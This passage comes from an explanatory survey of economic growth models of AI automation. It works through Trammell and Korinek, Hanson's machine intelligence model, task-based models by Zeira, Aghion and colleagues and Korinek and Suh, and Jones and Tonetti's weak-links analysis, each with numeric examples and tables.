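The first term reflects the rising output of existing machines, and the rest reflects growth in the number of machines. Growth depended on how fast technology was improving when production needed workers, and now it also depends on how good the technology already is. Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate rises without limit and output follows a double exponential.

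Suppose the saving and depreciation rates are the same as before, A starts at 1 and technology improves by 2% a year. Growth starts at 2% + 25% − 5% = 22%. After 35 years A has doubled, and growth is 2% + 50% − 5% = 47%. After another 35 years it is 97%.

Technology does not have to improve faster than before. The same 2% improvement would have given steady growth of 3% a year if workers were still necessary and capital had an exponent of 1/3. Replacing workers accounts for most of the initial jump from 3% to 22%, and continued improvement adds about half a percentage point in the first year. For the first few years, growth would be hard to distinguish from a constant 22%. By the time it reaches 47%, however, output has risen about 95,000-fold, compared with 1,000-fold over the same period if technology had stayed fixed.

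For growth to keep accelerating, the machines must improve. If each worker produces more every year but machines do not improve, growth still settles at sA − d, provided that rate is higher than the rate at which workers improve. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to switch from making workers more productive to improving machines once machines do the work, because workers will no longer limit output and improving machines will be more profitable.

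Output grows superexponentially even if A improves linearly. If A rises by 0.02 every year instead of by 2%, the machine stock's growth rate still rises by half a percentage point a year indefinitely. Trammell and Korinek note that the growth rate of such an economy rises without limit as long as A does, even if a fixed number of human researchers produce the improvements and A's percentage growth keeps slowing.

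Growth would stop accelerating if A reached a ceiling. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so a machine needs roughly 1/A years to build a copy of itself. If that time can never fall below three months, A cannot exceed 4, and growth levels out at 95% a year. This is the minimum generation time from the discussion of feedback delays, applied to factories.

The feedback is also weaker than on a hyperbolic path. The growth rate rises because technology improves over time, but a larger economy does not improve its technology any faster unless machines also take over research.

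### Land and other inputs that nobody can expand

Machines may be able to replace workers and still need land, minerals or energy. Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson in adding a fixed input, which they call land, with a Cobb-Douglas formula. Once machines do all the work, output approaches

Y = A × K^a × W^(1−a)

where W is the fixed amount of land and 1 − a is land's share of income. A again multiplies the whole formula. This is the same equation as for the economy that needed workers, except that land has taken the place of labour. The long-run growth rate is therefore again g_A/(1 − a).

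If technology improves by 1% a year, an economy with a capital share of a third grows at 1.5%. If machines replace workers and land receives 5% of income, the capital share is 95% and growth is 1%/0.05 = 20%. Growth is faster because each improvement sets off a much longer chain of investment, whose effects on output (1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + …) add up to 20 times the initial effect.

The growth rate is very sensitive to land's share of income. It is 10% if that share is a tenth and 100% if it is a hundredth. Trammell and Korinek therefore call the land limit a technicality when land's share is small. Land prevents superexponential growth, but the constant growth rate rises without limit as land's share approaches zero.

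The path towards that rate also supports their remark. Suppose the economy's yearly output is at first worth a third of its machine stock, roughly the ratio in rich countries today. Saving and depreciation are still 25% and 5%, and technology improves by 1% a year. The table shows output's growth rate with and without land.

| Years after machines replace workers | Growth without land | Growth with land at 5% of income |
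|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| 150 | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Long run | rises without limit | 20% |

Land can be ignored in predictions over a few decades, because growth accelerates in both economies and the difference between them is small. After a century, the difference is large.

The table also shows that this economy is still far from its long-run growth rate of 20% after 150 years. Growth is about 20% from the start only if the machines are productive enough to produce output equal to their own value every year. The land share determines the long-run growth rate, while the productivity of the machines and the saving rate determine how soon the economy reaches it.

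If technology also stops improving, output levels off, as it did in the economy that needed workers, but at a much higher level. With one unit each of machines, land and technology at the start, output initially grows at 19% a year. The growth rate takes 73 years to halve, by which time output has risen about 16,000-fold. Output eventually levels off at 19 trillion times its starting level, compared with 2.24 times when workers were the limit.

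The figure of 19 trillion can't be taken literally, because the Cobb-Douglas formula allows more machines to make up for a lack of land indefinitely. If land or energy is a gross complement to machines, it puts a hard limit on output, and its owners eventually receive almost all income. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is still far away. They put the natural resource share of income below 5% and find no clear sign that it is rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

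Erdil and Besiroglu estimate less room for growth, with energy use able to grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold. If output needed resources in fixed proportion, a hundredfold expansion would take 23 years at 20% growth. That is long enough to transform an economy but shorter than the 35 years that growth took to rise from 22% to 47% in the earlier example. A hard resource limit could therefore allow the initial jump in growth but prevent most of the later acceleration.

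Beyond that point, growth would depend on technology that gets more output from each unit of land or energy. Trammell and Korinek note that energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier in the long run. They suggest that such technology may be why resources have remained a small part of the economy.

Replacing workers with machines has four basic outcomes if machines are productive enough to sustain growth and land enters production through a Cobb-Douglas formula.

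| | Fixed technology | Steadily improving technology |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace every scarce input | Exponential growth at sA − d | Double exponential growth |
| Output also needs a fixed input such as land | Growth slows and output levels off | Faster exponential growth at g_A/(1 − capital share) |

### Could people stop the acceleration by saving less?

All these examples hold the saving rate constant. If people became so rich that they stopped investing, growth could slow even without a physical limit. Trammell and Korinek show that this is unlikely in an economy whose machines keep improving.

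In their argument, the interest rate has to match what a machine earns, A. As A grows exponentially, so does the interest rate, and money left to compound grows double exponentially. People who plan their spending over time give up consumption today as long as the return makes it worthwhile. In the standard model, their consumption grows in proportion to the value of the compounded investment raised to a fixed positive power, apart from a correction for impatience. The power is small for people who strongly prefer steady consumption, but a double exponential raised to any fixed positive power, such as one half, is still a double exponential. Consumption therefore still grows superexponentially.

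Saving can fall fast enough to prevent this only if people's resistance to postponing consumption rises without limit as they get richer. Under ordinary assumptions, then, saving behaviour does not change the type of growth, though it can make a large difference to the speed.

Growth can also slow if income moves to people who save less. Trammell and Korinek discuss a model by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which young people work and save half their wages, while old people spend everything they own. When robots become twice as productive, wages eventually fall by 29%. The young then save less, and the loss of investment outweighs the gain from better robots. Output rises for one period and then falls below its original level.

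This result depends on wage earners doing all the saving. In practice, people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. Trammell and Korinek therefore think a shift of income towards capital would more likely raise saving and growth.

### Replacement without a breakthrough

The models so far begin when machines become good enough to replace workers. Trammell and Korinek show that replacement can also begin because wages have risen, even if the machines have not changed. Suppose that a robot able to do any job already exists but is too expensive to use. As the economy accumulates other machines and improves its technology, each worker produces and earns more, while the price of the robot stays the same. Eventually, using the robot costs less than paying workers to do the same work.

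In their model, this happens once

K/L > P × a/(1 − a)

where P is the price of a robot that does one worker's job, K/L is the value of capital per worker and a is again the exponent on capital. With a = 1/3, the robot is worth building if it costs less than twice the capital per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, give about $424,000 per worker. The threshold is therefore close to $850,000. A robot that cost four times as much would become worth building after 69 years if capital per worker grew at 2% a year.

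From then on, the economy splits its capital between ordinary machines and robots, and output takes the form AK + BL. Any further improvement in technology makes growth superexponential unless land or another fixed input limits it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, even if current economic data show no sign of it.

The conclusion assumes that a machine can do all human work at some price and that wages will rise far enough to reach that price. The $850,000 threshold is far above the $15,000 or even $150,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for the computing power to match one worker. If those estimates are roughly right, the timing depends much more on when machines can do all the work than on how long wages take to rise.

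## Hanson's 2001 model of machine intelligence, worked with numbers

In the AK model, growth after replacement depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year, which nobody can measure yet. Hanson gets around this by treating machine workers as a kind of computer, since economists do know how fast computers have become cheaper. Output follows a Cobb-Douglas formula:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

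M stands for ordinary computers, which make people's work more productive without replacing it. K is all other capital, including education and training, and A is the general technology level. Labour, L, is the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers. Technology improves at the rate g_A, the human population grows at the rate n, and the price of computers falls at the rate p. These three rates are exogenous, meaning that they are set outside the model and nothing in its economy can change them.

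A machine worker costs as much as an ordinary computer, so investors buy whichever earns more. While computers are scarce, they earn more as ordinary computers, and nobody builds machine workers. As computer prices fall, ordinary computers become plentiful, an extra one earns less, and wages rise. With Hanson's values, the two earn the same once there is one ordinary computer for every 12.5 workers, where one computer means enough hardware to do one worker's job. From then on, workers compete with ever cheaper machines, and wages fall along with the price of computers.

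### The growth rate before and after replacement

On a steady path, other capital grows as fast as output, at the rate g. The stock of computers grows faster, at g + p, because the economy spends a constant share of its output on them and each dollar buys more every year. Human workers multiply at the rate n, while machine workers, being computers, multiply at g + p. Output grows at the rate of technology plus the growth rate of each input times its exponent:

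- before replacement, g = g_A + αn + βg + γ(g + p)
- after replacement, g = g_A + βg + (α + γ)(g + p)

Solving each equation for g gives

- before replacement, g = (g_A + αn + γp)/(1 − β − γ)
- after replacement, g = (g_A + (α + γ)p)/(1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, so p is 0.693/2, or 34.7% a year. The growth rates are then

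- before replacement, (1% + 0.375% + 0.693%)/0.48 = 4.3%
- after replacement, (1% + 9.36%)/0.23 = 45%

The doubling time of the world economy falls from 16 years to 18 months. The machine workforce grows by 80% a year and doubles about every ten months, while wages halve every two years. Incomes could still rise quickly if people kept a constant share of all capital, including the machine workers.

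### Cheaper computers and replacement

Much of this jump disappears if computers stop getting cheaper. With p at zero, the same formulas give 2.9% before replacement and 4.3% after.

| Computer prices | Growth before replacement | Growth after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Halve every four years | 3.6% | 25% |
| Halve every two years | 4.3% | 45% |

Replacement and falling computer prices each add about one and a half percentage points to growth on their own, but together they add 42. Cheaper computers affect only the 2% of output that depends directly on computers before replacement, but 27% afterwards, when the economy can also reinvest the gains in every input, including labour. The same fall in prices therefore contributes 28 times as much to growth as before.

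The full rise in growth depends on machine workers themselves getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek consider a variant in which technology improves equipment but not robots. Growth still rises after replacement, though by less, and wages stagnate instead of falling. If Hanson's model uses the same assumption, so that ordinary computers get cheaper while machine workers keep a constant price, growth after replacement is 7.4% a year. This case could apply if a robot body made up most of the cost of a machine worker.

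Hanson later separated the causes in much the same way in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay in IEEE Spectrum. The first is that an economy can build machine workers far faster than it can raise and educate people, which he estimates could double or quadruple growth on its own. The second is the falling cost of computing, and the third is faster innovation as more people use and study computers. With the 2001 numbers, the first cause multiplies growth by only about one and a half, and the main version of the model leaves out faster innovation.

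Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the result as growth at roughly the pace at which computing improves. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses different equations to reach the related conclusion that long-run growth is proportional to the growth of computing and robots once machines do all the work of production. In Hanson's formula, each percentage point of yearly decline in computer prices adds (α + γ)/(1 − α − β − γ) = 1.17 points to growth, a number that is close to one only because of the exponents chosen.

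### Why the growth rate is constant

The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71%. Hanson uses these diminishing returns to rule out superexponential growth. The difference between 0.77 and 1, which is 0.23, has the same role as land in the previous section and appears in the denominator of the growth formula.

The next table uses proportionally higher values for all three exponents. It also uses slower growth in general technology, to keep the economy growing at 4.3% before replacement.

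| Sum of the exponents | Growth after replacement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 45% | 18 months |
| 0.92 | 152% | 5.5 months |
| 0.95 | 235% | 3.5 months |
| 1 | No constant rate | Shrinks towards zero |

In the second case, where the exponents are 20% higher, Hanson reports a doubling time of less than six months. The third case corresponds to a fixed input that receives 5% of income, about the upper limit that Trammell and Korinek give for natural resources. If the exponents sum to one, the denominator is zero and the result is again a Type I explosion, as Trammell and Korinek note for their version of the model. The 45% rate therefore seems low for an economy that depends so little on land, and it is constant because of an assumption.

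The model also leaves out some sources of delay. New capital is ready for use at once and never wears out. The formula for g does not contain a saving rate, so saving affects only how soon growth reaches its long-run rate, as in the economy with land. If investors discount the future by 3% a year and have the logarithmic preferences Hanson gives as an example, the economy must invest about 31% of its output on the steady path before replacement and 73% on the one after. If it instead kept spending the same fractions of output on computers and on other capital as before replacement, growth would rise gradually, to about 14% after ten years and 23% after twenty.

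Construction delays may matter less. In a related model, Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

### Learning by doing

Hanson announced the model on a mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). A reader suggested an endogenous growth model, in which technology responds to the economy. Hanson replied in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) that such models can more easily produce different growth rates and that economists agree less about how to build them. Hanson used rates from outside the model "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications".

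The published paper nevertheless includes one endogenous version, based on learning by doing, the idea that people get better at producing something with experience. General technology rises with total past output raised to a power η (eta), and computer prices fall with total past computer use raised to a power ψ (psi). Hanson sets η = 0.232 and ψ = 0.889 so that growth before replacement is the same as in the main model. With these values, each doubling of past output raises technology by 17%, and each doubling of past computer use cuts computer prices by 46%.

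On a steady path, technology now grows at ηg. Computer prices fall at p = ψ(g + p), because the stock of computers grows at g + p, and rearranging gives p = ψg/(1 − ψ). (The paper prints this step with output in place of computers, but its final formula requires computers.) Let h be the exponent on human labour and m the exponent on everything that computers do, so that h + m = 0.27. The growth rate is

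g = hn/(1 − F), where F = β + η + m/(1 − ψ)

F measures the total feedback from growth to further growth. The only outside source of growth is now human population growth, n, which the feedback amplifies. Successive rounds of feedback add up to a factor of 1/(1 − F), as in the previous section's chain of investment, but they now include learning.

| Human exponent h | Feedback F | Growth rate | Doubling time |
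|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.913 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.994 | 64% | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 1.003 | No constant rate | Keeps shrinking |

When h falls from 0.25 to 0.241, machines have taken over less than 4% of labour's contribution. With growth rates set outside the model, this would shorten the doubling time from 16 years to 14, but with learning it falls to 13 months. At 0.24, each round of growth causes more growth than the round before, and the sum has no limit. If the economy keeps investing a constant share of its output, output then reaches infinity in a finite time, because each feedback in the model is a power of the level already reached. Ord's result on generation times implies that a minimum construction time would remove the infinity but not necessarily the acceleration.

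The same model can therefore produce either faster exponential growth or superexponential growth. In both versions, the direct effect of replacement is to move part of labour's exponent from people, who multiply slowly, to machines, which multiply as fast as investment allows. When rates of progress are set outside the model, the feedback after full replacement is 0.77 and growth settles at a faster exponential. Learning adds to the feedback, and growth keeps accelerating if the total exceeds one.

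#### How much depends on the strength of learning

Hanson's values for η and ψ rest on the strong assumption that experience accounts for all technological progress. If it accounts for only half the progress in general technology and half the fall in computer prices, with the rest coming from outside, feedback reaches one when machines have taken over 77% of labour's contribution instead of 4%. If experience accounts for a quarter, growth settles at a constant rate of about 103% a year even after machines fully replace labour.

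The exact threshold is therefore not very useful as a forecast. The more informative result seems to be that, with Hanson's exponents, once machines do all the work, moderately strong learning is enough for superexponential growth but weak learning is not.

The table also doesn't show how soon the economy would reach these growth rates. Experience accumulates slowly, so just after h falls to 0.241, growth is only 5%. In the model, the growth rate then takes a century or more to double. With h at 0.24, growth follows almost the same path over that period, although it eventually rises without limit, while growth at 0.241 levels off at 64%. A sudden acceleration would require machines to take over much more of the work.

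#### Objections to the outside rates

Sandberg points out that Hanson's main model does not let technical progress speed up as the economy grows, and that including this effect would make the transition faster. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that standard research-based growth models produce superexponential growth once machines can replace workers, because extra output then pays for both more machines and more research.

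In their version, this happens if the exponent on accumulable inputs plus the returns to research is above one. They take the returns to research to be 0.32, based on estimates for the US economy, so any exponent above 0.68 is enough, and Hanson's 0.77 would qualify. The returns to research play the same role in their condition as η does in the learning model, and 0.32 is somewhat higher than Hanson's 0.232. By their condition, Hanson's diminishing returns are too weak to keep growth exponential, and it stays exponential only because the rate of progress is set from outside the model.

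Learning by doing can also slow progress. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may need information that only real economic activity can supply. If so, a very large number of machine researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate more of it. Progress would then depend on output, as in Hanson's learning version, and could not get far ahead of the economy through computing power alone.

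Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objects that the machines in the model only do human work more cheaply every year. The model does not include machines that are smarter than any person, or the possibility that such machines could invent still smarter ones. This makes it a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, though it remains useful for the narrower question of how cheap substitutes for human workers would affect growth.

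### Jobs that people keep and jobs that machines take gradually

In the main model, machines become able to compete for every job at the same moment. Hanson relaxes this assumption in two ways, both with rates of progress set outside the model.

Some jobs may stay human because customers want a person to do them, perhaps for the status of being served by one. If the human exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, growth after replacement is 31% a year and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The effect on wages is much larger, as they rise with output per person, by almost 30% a year, instead of falling with computer prices.

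The other variant has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do all the jobs below a dividing line, which moves up as computers get cheaper. The growth formula is almost the same as before, but the exponents shift gradually from people to computers. Two extra terms tend to slow growth when computers have few jobs and speed it up when they have nearly all, so growth before and after the transition can differ even more than in the simple model. Hanson finds the same pattern in a third version that separates hardware, software and education from other capital.

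Computers could still take over jobs quickly. Hanson supposes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. For computers to go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters, computer labour per human worker must then rise 27-fold. The wider range of jobs contributes a factor of three. Over four years, computer prices that halve every two years contribute a factor of four, and growth in output per person of 22% a year contributes the remaining 2.25.

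The result does not depend much on the assumed growth of 22%. If output per person grew at the pre-replacement rate of 2.8% a year, the same takeover would last just under six years. The assumed threefold advantage matters more. If it were a hundredfold, the takeover would last about 15 years.

Both variants combine jobs through a Cobb-Douglas formula, so the jobs that people keep slow growth down without putting a ceiling on output.

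## Replacing workers in some tasks but not others

Machines rarely take over a whole job at once, so economists often divide production into tasks, such as ploughing a field or checking an invoice, and model machines as taking over a growing share of them. The effect on growth depends mainly on whether abundant output from the automated tasks can make up for a shortage of output from the rest.

### Zeira's model

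Aghion and colleagues start from a simple version that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Either workers or machines do each task, and the tasks combine through a Cobb-Douglas formula. Combining the tasks gives the same equation as before, Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), and the same long-run growth rate of output per worker, g_A/(1 − a). But a is now the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance.

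If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 3% when they do two thirds and 6% when they do five sixths. Halving the share of tasks done by humans doubles the growth rate. A single step of automation therefore produces faster exponential growth. If a series of steps eventually ends, growth accelerates only during the transition. If the human share kept halving forever, the growth rate would rise without limit.

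Each step also takes a long time to have its full effect. Suppose the saving rate is 25%, the depreciation rate is 5%, and machines go from doing a third of the tasks to doing two thirds. Leaving aside any jump in output when the switch happens, growth rises immediately from 1.5% to 2%, because the existing growth in machines now contributes twice as much to output growth. It then takes 30 years to reach 2.5%, because the economy has to build the extra machines it can now use.

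The model does not fit the past century well. Aghion and colleagues point out that automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, while growth rates and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. By Zeira's formula, capital's share of income should have risen to 81% and growth should have become three and a half times as fast. Capital's share actually rose from 35% to 42%, and growth did not speed up.

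The task estimates come from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". But even if machines had taken over tasks at half the estimated pace, they would still be doing about 57% of tasks, well above capital's share.

### Why the remaining human tasks limit output

Aghion and colleagues explain the stability by making tasks gross complements. Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure machines so that one machine does as much of a task as one worker. Each automated task then gets K/b machines, and each human task gets L/(1 − b) workers. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of these amounts, a kind of average that depends mostly on the smallest values:

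1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L

Suppose machines can do half the tasks and there is one unit each of machines and labour. Output is 2. Increasing machines to ten units raises output to 3.6, but no number of machines can raise it above 4. With ten units, capital's share of income also falls from a half to 9%, because the automated tasks become so cheap that spending on them shrinks.

Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. This pattern, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967, is now known as Baumol's cost disease. It makes growth depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

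Automating more tasks raises output much more than adding machines does. In the economy with ten units of machines, doubling the machines raises output from 3.6 to 3.8. If machines instead take over half of the remaining human tasks, so that b rises from 50% to 75%, output rises to 8.4 and its ceiling rises from 4 to 16. The workers can now concentrate on half as many tasks, which has the same effect as quadrupling the workforce. Spreading the machines over more tasks makes each one count for only 44% as much as before, but this matters less because machines are plentiful.

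Automation therefore works like a technology that makes workers more productive and machines less productive. This holds only if tasks are gross complements and each automated task has at least as many machines as each human task has workers.

In Zeira's model, a single step of automation permanently raises the growth rate. When tasks are complements, it instead raises the ceiling on output, in this example from 4 to 16, and growth stops at that ceiling if nothing else improves. Even steady growth then requires machines to keep taking over tasks.

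### Automating a constant fraction of what remains

If machines take over a fraction θ (theta) of the remaining human tasks every year, Aghion and colleagues show that the effective supply of labour grows at

θ/(1 − σ)

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, taking over 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2% a year, with no growth in the workforce and no other technical progress.

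In their simulation, the economy starts with no automated tasks, and effective labour grows by 2% a year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but growth stays steady and capital's share of income levels off at about a third. People end up doing a vanishing share of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of the income, because the automated tasks have become cheap. At an elasticity of 0.5, capital's long-run share is (g + d)/s, which is 28% for a saving rate of 25% and 35% for a saving rate of 20%.

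Jones and Tonetti's estimates fit this pattern well. They estimate that the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so the human share fell by 1.6% to 1.9% a year in each period. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, this pace gives growth of about 2.5% a year in the simple model, not far from the 2% that the United States has averaged.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, suggest why the fraction might be constant. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum machines can manage grows by a constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law. If the difficulty of tasks follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail with no upper limit, each doubling of that maximum lets machines do the same fraction of the remaining tasks. Suppose that the maximum doubles every two years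 and machines replace workers in 1% of the remaining tasks each year. If it instead doubled every six months, as the computing power used for leading AI systems had been doing, machines would replace workers in 4% each year. At an elasticity of 0.5, annual growth would rise from 2% to 8% and stay there.

#### Automation combined with better technology

The steady path requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues also simulate an economy whose general technology improves by 2% a year, and choose the pace of automation so that capital's share of income does not change. Output then grows at

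g = g_A + b × g_K

where g_K is the growth rate of the machine stock. If machines and output grew at the same rate, this would become g_A/(1 − b), the same as Zeira's formula. Growth would be 3.3% with 40% of tasks automated and 5% with 60%. As b rises, the economy keeps chasing a higher growth rate, so growth speeds up more and more for 150 years while workers and owners of capital keep the same shares of income.

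Automation stops in year 150 of this simulation. Human tasks then become the bottleneck again, and the model implies that growth falls back towards 2%. The income shares would not have shown that growth was accelerating or that the acceleration was temporary.

In a third simulation, 30-year periods of automation alternate with 30-year periods without any, and technology improves by 0.4% a year. Growth and capital's share rise and fall, and at times the share is high while growth is slow, as in the United States in recent decades. Aghion and colleagues conclude that either growth or capital's share will usually tend to rise, and sometimes both will. They add that economists don't know enough about how automation responds to incentives to say which pattern to expect.

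### When automation outruns the supply of machines

All of this assumes that machines are plentiful. Korinek and Suh study what happens if machines become able to do new tasks faster than the economy can build them. They find that people and machines become interchangeable at the margin once

b ≥ K/(K + L)

If machines can do ten times as much work as the available workers, every task gets the same amount of work once machines can do 91% of tasks. Automating more tasks then does not raise output, because the tasks that only people can do no longer hold it back. Some people move into tasks that machines can also do, and output becomes proportional to K + L, where K is the amount of work machines can do and L is the amount people can do, even though machines still cannot do everything. The 91% threshold does not depend on how strongly tasks complement each other.

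Wages can fall steeply just before that point. In an example with ten times as many machines as workers and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by 85% as the share rises to 91%.

Beyond the threshold, the economy behaves like the AK model. Growth depends on how fast machines can multiply, which is 18% a year with Korinek and Suh's values. Their formulas give the following long-run growth rates at an elasticity of 0.5.

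| Remaining human tasks taken over each year | Growth of output | Growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| More than 18% | 18% | None, after a fall |

Faster automation means faster exponential growth, up to an automation rate of 9% a year. Above that rate, machines are the scarce input, and automating faster lowers wages without raising growth further.

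The limit also applies if machines take over all tasks by a fixed date. In one scenario, the human share of tasks falls in a straight line and reaches zero after 20 years. Effective labour would multiply by (20/(20 − t))² after t years and become infinite in year 20. Output stays finite because the machines to do all that work do not exist yet. Wages collapse before the last tasks are automated, and growth settles at 18%. If full automation takes five years instead, wages collapse after about three.

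A burst of automation can also leave many tasks that only humans can do. Korinek and Suh simulate a case in which wages collapse at first, but by about year nine the economy has built so many machines that labour is scarce again. Wages then recover, and further growth depends on slowly automating the remaining tasks. Such an economy could grow very fast for several years and then slow down, even if the trend in AI progress stayed the same.

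Growth stays at 18% because the machines in these simulations do not improve. If they did, growth would keep accelerating, as it does after full replacement. A fixed input slows growth. When Korinek and Suh assume that 10% of income goes to minerals in fixed supply, labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even if machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks a year, because the economy cannot keep adding machines fast enough.

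### How much weak links could delay growth

Charles Jones, who also worked on the model with Aghion, applies this reasoning to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The term "weak links" recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 when a rubber seal failed. Jones argues that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong may achieve little while the other three stay weak.

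Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if a group of tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If v is the share of output that the economy spends on those tasks today, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − v))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, a third of output | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
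| Tasks worth 95% of output | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would thus make people about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5. Unlimited free cognitive work of every kind would make them 19% richer at the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19% from the published version of Jones's essay, but for replacing half of all inputs. The formula would give that result at an elasticity of 0.2. If the elasticity were one or more, any of these changes would make output infinite.

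The figure of 19% is low partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, including where people work. Suppose capital, cognitive workers and manual workers each receive a third of output at the start, and the elasticity is 0.3. If all the cognitive workers move to manual tasks and do them as well as the people already there, output rises by 48% instead of 19%. If the stock of machines then grows in proportion to output, output eventually reaches 2.7 times its starting level. Spread over 20 years, that increase would add about five percentage points a year to growth. This large acceleration would be temporary unless machines also took over manual tasks.

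#### Forecasts from past automation

Jones and Tonetti also project growth in a model in which automation speeds up the search for new ideas as well as production. They find that automation mattered in the past mainly because it moved tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster. If firms had automated nothing after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of the growth that came from higher productivity between then and 2023. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but the weak links, the tasks left to people, would have limited growth.

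If AI continues this pattern, annual growth in their model rises from 2% now to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks to be automated.

- If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at them.
- If machines eventually take over everything, growth explodes.

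The two paths are almost identical for about 75 years. In a faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. If machines also take over every task in this version, incomes become infinite around 2060, and most of the acceleration comes when the last weak links disappear.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

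The model's logic is compatible with either forecast. Its slow pace comes from fitting the order and speed of automation to the years since 1950, when each new machine usually did a narrow range of tasks. A system that could learn most tasks at about the same time would break that pattern, and growth would then depend more on how fast the economy could build machines. But a forecast based on rapid progress in cognitive tasks alone leaves out the tasks that would become scarce as a result.

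### Whether new tasks would keep people scarce

Aghion and colleagues also discuss a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which inventors create new tasks for people as quickly as machines take over old ones. The automated share of tasks then stays constant, which could also explain stable growth and income shares.

Trammell and Korinek accept that this has happened before, recently with web developers and data scientists. They also warn that a list of today's tasks may make full automation look closer than it is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. But they argue that new tasks cannot protect workers indefinitely, because every task people will ever do draws on a finite set of physical and mental abilities. Machines that matched all those abilities could do a new task as soon as somebody invented it.

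Korinek and Suh reason similarly about small components of work. Writing instructions for an AI system is a new occupation made up of old activities, such as deciding what one wants, reading a result and judging whether it is good enough. Jones and Tonetti add that if tasks are gross complements, an extra task could lower output, because it is one more potential weak link.

The argument covers what machines can do, but people might still reserve some work for themselves. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples and find that enough such "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible. The effect on growth depends on how readily customers would accept substitutes for the reserved work. In Hanson's Cobb-Douglas model, reserved jobs only slow growth. If the reserved work is a gross complement to everything else, the whole economy can eventually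 grow only as fast as people get better at that work.

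## Replacing researchers across the economy

In most of the models so far, technology improved at a rate set outside the model. In practice that rate depends on research, which machines could also take over, perhaps before much of production. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues in which scientists and researchers ranked first among 11 groups of jobs in exposure to language models.

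### The research equation

Most of this literature uses an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology (A), L is the number of researchers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given team can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3.

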